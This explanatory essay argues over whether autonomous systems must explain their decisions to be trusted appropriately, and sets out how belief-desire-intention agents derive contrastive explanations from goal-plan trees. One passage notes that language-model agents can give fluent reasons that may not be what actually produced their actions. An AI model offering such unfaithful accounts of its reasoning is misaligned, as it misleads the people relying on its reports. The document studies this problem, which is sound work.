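# Explanation as a basis for trusting autonomous AI systems

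## The argument that a system must explain itself to be trusted

An autonomous system makes decisions and acts on them without a person approving each one. Self-driving cars, drones, care robots and software assistants can all work this way. In a 2017 article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, the computer scientist Michael Winikoff argued that people need such systems to explain their decisions as well as work well. His example is software that coordinates disaster relief by giving rescuers their tasks and locations. A rescuer receives a task that is correct for the whole operation but looks odd to him because he sees only his own part. Winikoff thought he would be unlikely to trust the task without an explanation.

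The software in this example has not failed, but the man who receives its odd order cannot tell whether the order came from good software or bad. An explanation might help him tell. Explanation also matters to the argument because it helps people understand a system, including its limits, and establish what went wrong after a failure.

### What the terms mean

Winikoff defines autonomy by the absence of human approval. *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020), which Winikoff co-wrote, defines it slightly differently, calling a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions, or take its own actions, without human supervision or control. Winikoff's definition excludes programs that only advise a person, who then decides, but some of the evidence for his argument comes from such programs.

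An explanation answers why a system did what it did, in a form that the person asking can use. In *Towards Trusting Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff (2018) calls for systems that a person can question about a particular decision, over several rounds if necessary. He gives the example of a care robot with a "why-did-you-do-that button", taken from a 2016 report by the IEEE, the engineers' association.

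A why-question often implies a comparison. The rescuer may want to know why he should search this street instead of the one where he can hear people calling. Winikoff (2024), in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, calls such questions contrastive and the alternative (here, the other street) the foil. An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the behaviour and plausible if people find it convincing, and it can be either without the other.

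Trust has many definitions. In *Managing Risk in Disaster Scenarios with Autonomous Robots* (2009), Stormont and Allan start from one by Diego Gambetta, editor of a well-known 1988 collection of papers on trust. Gambetta defines trust as how likely a person thinks it is that another agent will perform a particular action, when he must judge this before he can monitor the action and his own choices depend on it.

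Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one feels about the system. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) treats trust as an attitude that favours the decision to rely, and *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) points out that people can rely on a system they barely trust. For example, a rescuer with no better information might go where the software sends him while doubting that it is right.

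Winikoff's question is about appropriate trust, by which he means that people come to trust systems that are worthy of trust and not those that are unworthy. More trust is therefore not the aim. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) explains that people misuse a system when they trust it more than it merits and leave a good one unused when they trust it too little. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) found "calibrated trust" in 16 articles, "appropriate reliance" in eight and "warranted trust" in six, and reports that researchers often use terms like these interchangeably.

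*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a stricter definition, under which trust is appropriate, or warranted, when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a rescuer trusts excellent software because he likes its voice. His trust matches the software's merit only by luck, since he would have trusted bad software with the same voice. On this definition, explanation is useful because it is one way a system's merits could become visible to the person who has to judge them.

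### Recourse, explanation, verification and validation

Winikoff names three prerequisites for appropriate trust. One is recourse, which means that a person harmed by the system has some way to get compensation. No system is perfect, and recourse makes it reasonable to trust one that will sometimes fail. Compensation could come through a lawsuit, but Winikoff worries about individuals taking multinational manufacturers to court. He suggests insurance as an alternative, modeled on New Zealand's national scheme, which covers all residents and visitors for personal injury.

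Explanation lets people understand particular decisions. Winikoff considered it especially important when a system's behaviour is correct but not obviously so, as in the disaster-relief example.

Verification and validation provide assurance, before deployment, that a system's behaviour has certain key properties in all situations. Winikoff argued that ordinary testing cannot give this assurance because autonomous systems behave in too many different ways for testers to try them all. He therefore wanted formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about what a program can do. One might prove, for instance, that a car will never accelerate when it has detected another car directly ahead. The proof covers the car's decisions but not whether its sensors will detect the other car, which engineers have to check separately by testing the whole system.

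The prerequisites for trust support one another. A person seeking compensation has to show what caused the harm, so the system must record enough for an audit. Its explanation of its decision can also form part of the evidence.

Winikoff called all three prerequisites necessary but did not claim that together they are sufficient. The paper adds a fourth element, the ability to reason with human values such as privacy and safety, which he considered desirable but not essential. The article for The Conversation instead lists explanations, recourse and human values, and mentions verification only in a remark about certification. Winikoff would have preferred to find the prerequisites by experiment, but nobody had yet run the experiments, so he called his proposals "educated guesses". Researchers have since begun to run such experiments. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), for example,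 studies programs that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.

He also limited the argument to tasks where people accept autonomy in the first place, which may exclude, for example, sentencing prisoners. He left out systems that learn and change over time, partly because a check on the design may not hold after the system changes. Today's language-model agents learn their behaviour from vast amounts of text and from practice tasks, rather than following goals and plans that a programmer wrote down and an explanation could cite. They can give a fluent reason for almost anything they do, but nothing in how they are built ensures that this reason produced the action.

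### Earlier evidence from physicians and rescuers

Winikoff drew on older work about people who might have to use such systems in their jobs. In *An analysis of physician attitudes regarding computer-based clinical consultation systems*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed physicians about programs that advise on diagnosis and treatment. Of the 146 physicians who answered, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford University in August 1980. The other 61 were among 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local physicians who had received the questionnaire by post. Each physician considered 15 statements about what a consultation program should be able to do. Scores could range from −2 to +2, and a positive score meant that the physicians thought the capability important. The table gives seven of the average scores.

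| What the program should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be portable and flexible | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

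Explanation ranked first of the 15 capabilities, and the two statements that demanded perfection ranked near the bottom. This order was fairly stable. Subgroups of physicians did not differ noticeably in their demands. Half of the course participants filled in the questionnaire again after the course. They demanded more of the programs overall (0.72 on average, up from 0.44) but ranked the capabilities the same way.

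Winikoff interpreted the survey as showing that physicians cared more about understanding a system than about it always being right. This reading is fair only if "always" is kept, because the physicians rated the importance of infallibility, and none of the 15 statements was about whether a program should be right as often as a good doctor. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would accept a program that performed as well as a human expert, provided that it could also explain itself and was natural to use. The survey is therefore not evidence that doctors would give up correct advice for the sake of a good explanation.

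The survey also does not directly address Winikoff's question. It dealt with programs that advise a doctor who then decides, and it measured what would make doctors accept such programs rather than whether they would trust the right ones. Almost all the respondents had ties to a single medical centre, and Teach and Shortliffe acknowledged that they could not generalise with certainty to physicians across the country. They also recommended that explanations be "understandable and persuasive", but a false explanation can meet both criteria.

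The other source is Daniel Stormont, who wrote in 2008 about trust in autonomous systems in hazardous environments such as disaster sites. He accepted that reliability matters but suggested, in a line Winikoff quotes, that "a more important reason for lacking confidence may be the unpredictability of autonomous systems". A year later, Stormont and Allan ranked reliability first, and an earlier rescue deployment shows why. When a research team took two robots to the mudslides at La Conchita, California, in 2005, one robot lost a track on a lump of clay while its operator could still see it. A second attempt, inside a house, ended when the tracks caught in the carpet. People were steering the robots by remote control, so unexplained decisions did not cause the failures.

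Winikoff observed that unpredictability can also be a good sign, because software sometimes finds a solution that people have missed. He saw his two sources differ on this point. Teach and Shortliffe wanted a program to "seem reasonable" as it worked, and reported some researchers' view that it should therefore reason much as a physician does. Stormont, as Winikoff read him, saw a benefit in letting software find answers that are not obvious to people. A doctor needs little explanation to follow a program that reasons like a doctor, so designers who let software reason in its own way have to make it explain more.

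At about the same time, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) similarly wrote in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* that autonomous agents must be able to explain their decisions before people will trust them. They wanted an agent to state which alternatives it had considered, report what it did, and account for any departure from its plan, all in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar. Winikoff's claim is more demanding, since he also wants the trust to be deserved.

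### The argument in five premises

Winikoff did not set out his argument in numbered steps. The numbered version below adds the assumptions the argument needs.

1. **Opacity blocks warranted trust.** Opacity is the condition in which a given person cannot find out the facts that explain a system's behaviour. A person in that position cannot see what the system's merits are, so those merits cannot be what causes him to trust it.

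2. **Systems can produce faithful explanations.** Where a program works with explicit goals and beliefs, an explanation can cite them: it took this action because it was pursuing that goal and believed that a certain condition held. Winikoff also considered systems that decide in one way and explain themselves through a separate model of goals. He warned that the explanation and the actual reasoning may then differ.

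3. **Investigators can trace failures to their causes.** Winikoff later illustrated this with an imaginary accident in which a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. An investigator asks the system why it did not stop, and learns that another car was close behind and that no other manoeuvre was possible. Further questions reveal that the system had put avoiding the nearby cars first, because its image-processing component had not classified the pedestrian as human. The packages that the pedestrian was carrying had hidden too much of the body.

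4. **Correct surprises need explaining.** If a system does something right that the people concerned would not have predicted or chosen, they may take it for an error, as the rescuer might with his odd task. They need the reason in order to recognise the action as correct.

5. **People who receive explanations trust more appropriately.** They come to trust good systems more and bad systems less. Explanations that raised trust in every system alike would not satisfy this premise.

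The conclusion is that a system must be able to explain itself if people are to trust it appropriately.

The claim that a system must explain itself to be trusted depends mainly on the premise about opacity. If people can have good grounds to trust a system whose reasons they cannot discover, such as a long record of success, then explanation is helpful but not necessary. The premises about faithful explanations and the causes of failures concern what engineers and investigators can do. If these are false, the requirement might still be right, but no system could meet it, and on Winikoff's view nobody could then trust an autonomous system appropriately. The premise about people who receive explanations is psychological, and it could be false even if all the others are true. Explanations might help an accident investigator and still leave ordinary users trusting the wrong systems.

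## What opacity is, and when it is a reason to withhold trust

Opacity depends on who is asking and what they want to know. The reason for the rescuer's odd task may be obvious to a coordinator with a map of the whole operation. The engineer who wrote the software knows how it divides up work in general, but without that morning's data she cannot tell the rescuer why it assigned him this street.

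*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. Which elements are relevant can differ from person to person. For example, one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention.

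By this definition, almost everything is opaque to somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised 2026) gives bookbinding as an example. Humphreys therefore added a stronger notion, essential opacity, for cases where a person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. He thought most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to large language models, since neither users nor engineers can follow in real time the steps that lead to an output.

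Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), thinks that the real obstacle to understanding a computation is its size rather than its speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, but a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. Checking a long computer-aided proof line by line, however, might take more than a lifetime, and someone who had checked every line might still not understand how the lines together produce the result.

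Opacity may be more than missing information. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds Humphreys's definition too narrow and describes opacity as a disposition to resist both knowledge and understanding. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity does not come from a person's limitations at all. If so, teaching that person more would not remove it.

No explanation can remove essential opacity, because nobody could take in all the relevant elements. But an explanation can answer a particular question if only a few of those elements determine the answer. The rescuer does not need to know everything about the software to learn that another team has already reached the street where he hears people calling.

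### Secrecy, lack of skill and scale

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale and complexity of the systems.

A company can disclose software it has kept secret, but outsiders can also learn something about the software without the company's help. Bryson, in *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)* (2019), describes how they can feed a closed system many related inputs and see what changes the output. A rejected loan applicant might learn this way whether he would have been approved if he were a little younger. The company's own explanation may be less informative, since a company that might have to pay damages has a reason to choose a flattering one.

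When a system is opaque to people because they lack technical skill, an explanation in ordinary words can remove that opacity completely for the question at hand. Burrell traced the opacity that comes from scale to a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning, which involves a great many variables at once, and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Any explanation short enough for a person to follow has to leave out most of the computation, so it can reduce this opacity but not eliminate it.

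### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill and considers what remains opaque even to experts. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency, and a person can have any one without the others.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which a program turns input into output. Programmers can lack it even for programs they wrote. Climate modellers, for example, add patches with no theoretical motivation just to make the model work, and these patches may change what the algorithm is. An explanation can supply part of the missing knowledge for a single decision. A tool called LIME examines how a program's answers vary around one case and fits a simple formula to them. A doctor might then learn that the program diagnosed flu because the patient had a headache and was sneezing but not tired. The program never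 used such a short list, so the list would help her judge the diagnosis but not help an engineer find a fault in the program's inner workings.

Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about. A helpful explanation here maps the program's parts and how they interact. Such a map is much less useful for a neural network, whose parts are simple and very numerous. An engineer can trace every number through a small network and still not know why it classified an image correctly.

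Run transparency is knowledge of how a program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data it used. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data from a balloon-borne telescope, and reading the code would not reveal this. The data can also be faulty from the start. Courts have used programs that predict reoffending partly from earlier arrests. If the police arrest one racial group more often for the same crimes, the predictions will repeat that bias. An explanation that cites the data the program used can expose problems like these.

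Creel also counts a 2015 discovery by Google researchers as run transparency. They had an image classifier generate pictures of what it associated with the word "dumbbell", and the pictures showed dumbbells with arms attached. The researchers suspected that the network had never seen a dumbbell without someone lifting it. They probably would not have guessed this from its correct answers, because an arm in a photograph does make a dumbbell more likely.

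### Who needs to know

People ask different questions, so one explanation will not serve them all. In *The infrastructure of life part 2* (Robohub, 2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield listed five groups that need transparency for different reasons.

| Group | Why it needs transparency |
|---|---|
| Users | To understand what the system is doing and why |
| Safety certification agencies | To check the system's processes against safety standards |
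| Accident investigators | To trace the internal process that led to an accident |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | To inform the evidence they give |
| Wider society | To gain confidence in disruptive technologies such as driverless cars |

Winfield used the example of a care robot to show how much the answers would differ for different audiences. An elderly user would need replies she understands. Certifiers would need technical details and verified test results, and accident investigators would need data logs from something like an aircraft's flight recorder. The public would need something closer to a science documentary.

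He wanted transparency for users and the public because it builds trust. But a documentary that made the public confident in a dangerous car would build misplaced trust. To build appropriate trust, explanations must also show people where a system is likely to go wrong.

### The pneumonia model

An early example of an explanation that did this comes from a mid-1990s research project, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, scoring 0.86 on one dataset, while logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, scored 0.77. The score is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen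 survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

The researchers were also trying a program that learned readable rules. It was less accurate, but one of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk about the case, the researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A model that had learned the pattern might have recommended sending them home.

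Testing did not expose the danger because the test patients came from the same data as the training patients. Researchers commonly train a model on part of their data and test it on the rest. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues used was split into 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. The asthmatic patients in the test group had generally received the same intensive care, so the rule helped the model predict correctly that they would survive.

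The test concerned P(death | patient, usual care), the chance that a patient dies given the care such patients normally get. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs P(death | patient, treatment at home). For asthmatic patients, these two probabilities are very different. The researchers could not easily collect data on the second, since withholding care to train a model is usually unethical. Caruana (2022) adds in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the uncorrected model is the right one for a health insurer and needs repair only if doctors will use it to make treatment decisions.

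The researchers rejected the neural networks and chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct it by changing a single number. They knew ways to repair the networks too, such as retraining them without asthmatic patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive care, a network might recommend sending them home.

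Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate model that doctors could still read. It calculates a patient's risk by adding up separate contributions:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g is a function that converts this probability into a score, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is the contribution of one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is the contribution of a pair of features. A doctor can inspect every contribution as a graph. The model scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843. It had learned the asthma pattern again, but the researchers could remove the pattern by setting asthma's contribution to zero. In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspected that earlier or more aggressive care explained these patterns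 too.

The researchers inferred that the original neural networks must have learned the asthma rule because the rule-learning program had. Nobody found the rule inside the networks. The discovery also depended on people who knew that asthma is dangerous. If a false pattern had matched what the doctors expected, they might have overlooked it even in a model they could read.

### Whether a good record is enough

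Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work. Alex John London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, used this fact in 2019 to argue against requiring explanations from medical software. Doctors gave patients aspirin for most of a century before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors are justified in using such drugs because there is evidence that they work. London thought careful testing could justify using opaque software in the same way.

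A drug trial, however, tests what doctors will actually do, by comparing patients who get the drug with patients who do not. Nobody had tested the pneumonia networks this way, by following their advice and counting the deaths. London could reply that someone should have done so. The project did plan a clinical trial, but the researchers thought it too risky to include a model they could not understand. Even if a trial ultimately justifies trust, people may need some understanding of the system before they can responsibly run the trial.

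Juan Durán and several co-authors have turned the appeal to reliability into a general theory, computational reliabilism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, people are justified in believing a computer's results if the process that produced them "yields, most of the time, trustworthy results". They need not know why the process is reliable or what happens inside it. Evidence of its reliability can come from outside, such as from established methods, performance metrics and the experts' competence. The theory can therefore allow justified trust even in a system that is essentially opaque.

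The critics' best reply concerns errors. John Symons and Jack Horner argue that errors in software are not spread randomly. A program contains many branches, each of which runs only under certain conditions, and testers cannot try every path. A low error rate on the tested paths may therefore be weak evidence about the others. Alvarado adds that people need to know what kinds of errors a technical system makes, and where they come from, to judge whether it is reliable. He thinks opacity matters most when people are trying to find out how something fails.

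Suppose that the disaster-relief software assigns the right task 99 per cent of the time on dry streets but only 10 per cent of the time on flooded ones. If 1 per cent of the test cases involved floods, the software would have been right in about 98 per cent of all tests. In a disaster where half the streets were flooded, it would be right only about 55 per cent of the time. Rescuers who relied on the 98 per cent figure would be badly misled, even though it was accurate for the tests. If they knew that the software ignores the depth of the water, they could see that its test record did not apply.

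DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, hoped to produce this kind of knowledge with the explanation programme it launched in 2017. The programme's manager, David Gunning, told Communications of the ACM that users should know "the cases when they can trust it and when they shouldn't trust it". The evaluation therefore included asking users to predict whether a system would succeed at a new task.

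Engineers can also deal with changed conditions without an explanation, by testing the software on flooded streets or having it raise an alarm when its inputs look unlike anything in the tests. But they have to think of floods first, or notice that the water matters, and opacity makes both harder. Creel makes a related point against Humphreys, who suggested in 2004 that scientists stop insisting on transparency and improve opaque models by trial and error. She agrees that a record of success is important evidence, but she argues that scientists often can't check a computer's result independently, so they need some view of how the computer reached it to notice mistakes.

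The premise that opacity blocks warranted trust is therefore too strong. Good software tends to earn a good record, and people who trust it because of that record are responding to its merits. If conditions are like those in which the software earned its record, the rescuer has good grounds to follow an order he does not understand, though he cannot tell whether this order is one of the software's mistakes. Opacity gives him a reason to withhold trust when nobody has tested the software in conditions like his, or when nobody can tell whether the test conditions were like his.

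Demanding explanations everywhere would also do harm. Creel notes that doctors often decline to use diagnostic aids that give no reasons, even aids shown to reduce errors.

### Whether machines face a double standard

John Zerilli and colleagues raised a different objection in 2019, that human decision-makers are opaque too. A judge gives reasons for a ruling, but nobody inspects her brain to check whether those reasons caused the ruling. Zerilli and colleagues thought that people who demand much more than this from machines are applying a double standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

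Bryson agrees that people often do not know why they do things and learn to guess at their own reasons. She also thinks a full description of a network's inner workings would be useless. Auditors examining a bank ask for its accounts, not a map of its employees' synapses. The computer scientist Ernest Davis similarly argued in Communications of the ACM that a person who recognises a cat may mention its pointy ears and tail, but that this does not explain how he recognised it.

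This objection works against anyone who wants to know what every weight in a network does, but it is weaker against Winikoff, who asked for reasons in terms of goals and beliefs. People expect roughly the same from one another. For example, a human coordinator who sent a rescuer to an odd street would have to say why if the rescuer asked.

There are also good reasons to ask more of a machine than of a person. People know a good deal about how other people think and where they tend to go wrong. A doctor who predicted deaths as accurately as the pneumonia networks would almost certainly have known that asthma is dangerous, and her colleagues could have assumed so without asking her. They could not assume the same of a network just because it was accurate. Thousands of hospitals might also use the same program and repeat its mistakes, whereas a doctor's mistake affects only her own patients.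 If the reasons people give are often unreliable, that could be an argument for checking human decisions more carefully instead of checking machines less.

Bryson proposes relying mainly on accountability. She would require companies to keep records of how they built and tested their systems and, for most commercial systems, to let outsiders examine how inputs lead to outputs. As long as the law holds companies responsible for what their software does, she would let them decide how much of its inner workings to explain. This would give companies a reason to make their software safe and would help people seek compensation after an accident, but it would not help a rescuer who must decide immediately whether to follow an order.

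## How an agent can derive the reasons for its own action

A rescuer who receives an odd order from software needs the software itself to explain it. This is easiest for a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program built around explicit goals and beliefs. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) defines beliefs as what the agent knows about the world, desires as what it wants, and intentions as what it actually pursues with its actions. The framework goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who viewed people as planning agents.

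The programmer of a belief-desire-intention agent writes a library of plans. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) describes each plan as a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. When the trigger occurs and the agent believes the condition holds, it adopts the plan as an intention. A step can be an action or a smaller goal that needs its own plan. Because the agent uses these goals and conditions to choose its actions, a program can look them up afterwards to answer the question "why did you do X?"

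In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues based the content of an agent's answer on how people explain their own actions. The psychologist Bertram Malle had identified three types of reasons that people give: desires, beliefs and what he called valuings, which express a liking or dislike for an action or its outcome. In an agent's answer, a valuing is a statement that the agent preferred one option to another.

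### Goal-plan trees

A goal-plan tree shows every way an agent can pursue a goal. The overall goal is at the top and branches into smaller goals, and each branch ends in actions. An action has a pre-condition, which must be true before the agent can do it, and a post-condition, which is true afterwards. A goal has one or more children, and a child can have a condition that determines when the agent may use it. Each goal also has a type, and *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* uses five.

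| Type | How the agent pursues the goal |
|---|---|
| all | Does every child, in any order |
| seq | Does every child, in the given order |
| one | Chooses one child whose condition holds |
| sone | Checks the children in a fixed order and does the first whose condition holds |
| xone | Does one child, where the conditions of two children never hold together |

The types "all" and "seq" are AND nodes. The other three are OR nodes, where the agent chooses one option.

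Winikoff's standard example is an agent that wants coffee at a university. The coffee in the kitchen is free but bad, and the machine needs a staff card. A colleague called Ann has decent free coffee in her office. The coffee shop sells good coffee for money. The tree looks like this:

- getCoffee (one)
  - getKitchenCoffee (seq), if a staff card is available
    - getStaffCard (one)
      - getOwnCard, if the agent has its own card
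      - getOthersCard, if a colleague is available
    - goto(kitchen)
    - getCoffee(kitchen)
  - getOfficeCoffee (seq), if Ann is in her office
    - goto(office)
    - getPod
    - getCoffee(office)
  - getShopCoffee (seq), if the agent has money
    - goto(shop)
    - pay(shop)
    - getCoffee(shop)

### The rules that collect the reasons

To explain an action X, the program examines X's ancestors, which are all the goals above it in the tree.

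The agent collects as desires all the ancestors that are AND nodes. It leaves out OR nodes because the goal below them is more specific. For example, "I wanted kitchen coffee" already implies "I wanted coffee".

Some of the beliefs explain why the agent was able to do X. They are the pre-conditions of X and of the actions before it, and any conditions attached to X and its ancestors. The program leaves out a pre-condition if an earlier step was certain to make it true. For example, an agent that has used the kitchen machine will not mention being in the kitchen, because it walked there as part of the same plan.

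Other beliefs explain why the agent did not do something else. At a "one" node, the program collects the fact that an option's condition was false. At a "sone" node, it does so only for options before the chosen one, because the agent never reached the later ones. At an "xone" node, it collects nothing, because the chosen option's condition already rules out the others.

Valuings also come from "one" nodes. If another option was available and the agent did not take it, the program reports that the agent preferred the option it took.

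Under this last rule, the agent infers its preference from its choice, so an agent that picked at random between two available options would falsely report a preference. The rule also gives no reason for the preference. Winikoff and colleagues dealt with this by labelling each option with its quality, cost and distance, and telling the agent which of these matters most. The agent can then say that it chose kitchen coffee despite the poor quality because it was cheaper and closer than the shop's. It also reports failed attempts. If it walks to Ann's office for coffee, finds that she has left for a meeting and goes to the shop instead, its explanation includes the attempt to get coffee from her.

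### Why the agent fetched its own card

Suppose the agent fetches its own staff card, walks to the kitchen and gets coffee there. It could have borrowed a colleague's card, and it had money for the shop, but Ann was not in her office. Someone asks why it fetched its own card. The full answer has six factors, and the table shows what happens to each if the person instead asks, "Why your own card and not a colleague's?"

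| Factor | Where the program finds it | Own card instead of a colleague's? |
|---|---|---|
| Desire: to get kitchen coffee | AND node above the action | Removed |
| Belief: it has its own card | Condition and pre-condition of the action | Kept |
| Belief: a staff card is available | Condition on getKitchenCoffee | Removed |
| Belief: Ann is not in her office | Unavailable option at getCoffee | Removed |
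| Valuing: own card over a colleague's | Available option at getStaffCard | Kept |
| Valuing: kitchen coffee over shop coffee | Available option at getCoffee | Removed |

The foil, here a colleague's card, works as a filter. If A(X) is the set of X's ancestors and A(F) the set of the foil's ancestors, the program takes desires and ancestors' conditions only from

A(X) \ A(F)

which is the set of goals that lie above X but not above the foil. Fetching its own card and borrowing one both lie below getStaffCard, getKitchenCoffee and getCoffee, so this set is empty. That removes the desire for kitchen coffee and the belief that a staff card is available. Both are true, but they would have been equally good reasons to borrow a card.

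For rejected options and valuings, the program also looks at the lowest goal that X and the foil share, because the agent chose between them there. Here that goal is getStaffCard, so the program keeps the agent's preference for its own card. It drops the facts about Ann and the shop, which come from the choice at getCoffee, higher up. The agent answers that it had its own card and preferred to use it.

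The filter also drops the pre-conditions of everything the agent did before X, on the assumption that someone who asks about X found nothing odd in the earlier steps. It removes nothing in this example, because fetching the card was the agent's first action.

### When nobody names the alternative

When a question doesn't state the foil, the program has to consider every valid foil, meaning any action the agent could have done instead of X but didn't. Checking this exactly would require exploring all the ways the agent might have behaved. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* uses a simpler test. X and the foil must be below the same OR node, and each must be a possible first action on its branch. If X is fetching its own card, the valid foils are borrowing a colleague's card, walking to Ann's office and walking to the shop. Paying at the shop is not a valid foil, because the agent would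 have to walk there first.

When the person does not name an alternative, the program works out the answer for each valid foil and combines them, so it drops a factor only if every foil would remove it. This avoids leaving out the reason the person wanted, but it can produce a long answer. For example, walking to the shop and fetching the card share only the goal at the top of the tree, so the filter for that foil removes nothing and the answer includes all six factors.

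Guessing a single foil gives a shorter answer, but a wrong guess can make the answer useless. In Winikoff's example, a robot making a pancake flips it with a spatula when the first side is ready. The foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it, so the contrastive answer was "I did this because I have a spatula". That answer would not help someone who wondered why the robot did not wait a little longer, because the filter had removed the fact that the first side was ready.

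Another of Winikoff's scenarios has a similar problem. A drone has agreed to guide a rescuer, but its battery is low, so it flies towards a charging station. Its contrastive answer is that it flew towards the station instead of charging its battery because it was not at the station. The rescuer would presumably want to know why the drone left him, but the answer does not mention the low battery. Participants in Winikoff's study preferred the full answer in both scenarios. He recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

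### How much shorter the answers become

A contrastive answer is never longer than the full one, because the filter only removes factors. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* reports a test of how much the filter removes, using 1,000 random trees. Each tree had at least 20 nodes, no more than five levels, and up to five children per goal. Winikoff chose these limits so that the trees would resemble an existing one with 22 nodes. For every action in a tree, the program constructed a run in which the agent did that action, setting the conditions to true or false to fit. It then compared the full answer with the contrastive answer for each valid foil.

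When the full answer had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive answer stayed roughly constant, however long the full answer became. This is probably because, under the rules, a full answer grows with every earlier action that had a pre-condition and with every goal higher in the tree, while a contrastive answer covers only the part of the tree between the action and the point where the foil branches off. Contrastive answers were also much shorter than full ones on two trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics application.

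The test always gave the program a foil, so it does not show how much shorter the answers would be when people leave the foil unstated. In the coffee example, they would be no shorter. The test also counted every valid foil equally, although people may ask about some much more often than others.

### Finding the moment that ruled out the alternative

The tree can show that a false condition ruled out the foil, but not when the condition became false. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari use the agent's log to find this moment. In their example, a household robot goes to the fridge to get its owner a beer, finds none and orders some online. The owner asks why it ordered beer instead of getting one from the fridge.

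The program looks up the plan that led to the order. It then searches the library for plans that include getting a beer from the fridge, and picks the one whose conditions are most like those of the plan the robot used. If Pre stands for a plan's trigger and conditions, it calculates

Δ = Pre(foil plan) \ Pre(actual plan)

which gives whatever the foil plan needed and the actual plan did not. Here Δ contains one condition, that beer is available in the fridge. The program searches backwards through the log for the last event that made this condition false, and finds the point at which the robot stopped believing that there was beer in the fridge. Davies and Esfandiari calculate that Winikoff's method would identify the same missing beer, but it would not return the event.

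The event is not always informative. In another example, a car hears of heavy traffic to the right of a junction, changes its route and turns left. The foil plan required the belief that the route went right, and the last relevant event in the log is the removal of that belief. A passenger told only this would not learn about the traffic. The program can trace the removal further back only if the log links it to the plan that caused it.

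The method also has trouble explaining preferences. If the agent could have used either plan, no false condition explains its choice. The log would have to record whether the agent chose by priority, plan order or a tie-breaking rule. This record would also make it possible to check whether the agent actually had the preferences that Winikoff's rule infers.

### Which reasons people want to hear

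Earlier methods for BDI agents used fixed rules to pick out a small part of the tree. In *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, Harbers, Broekens and colleagues wanted virtual characters in training simulations to explain their actions to trainees. In one of Maaike Harbers's experiments, an agent with 26 goals carried out 16 actions in a firefighting scenario. Her rules explained an action by the goal directly above it, the goal above that, the belief that allowed the action, or what the agent would do next.

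People preferred different rules for different actions, commonly the goal directly above for some and the next action for others. A similar experiment led by Joost Broekens also found no rule that was best in every situation. Harbers suggested explaining an action with both the goal directly above it and the belief that made it possible, except in two situations.

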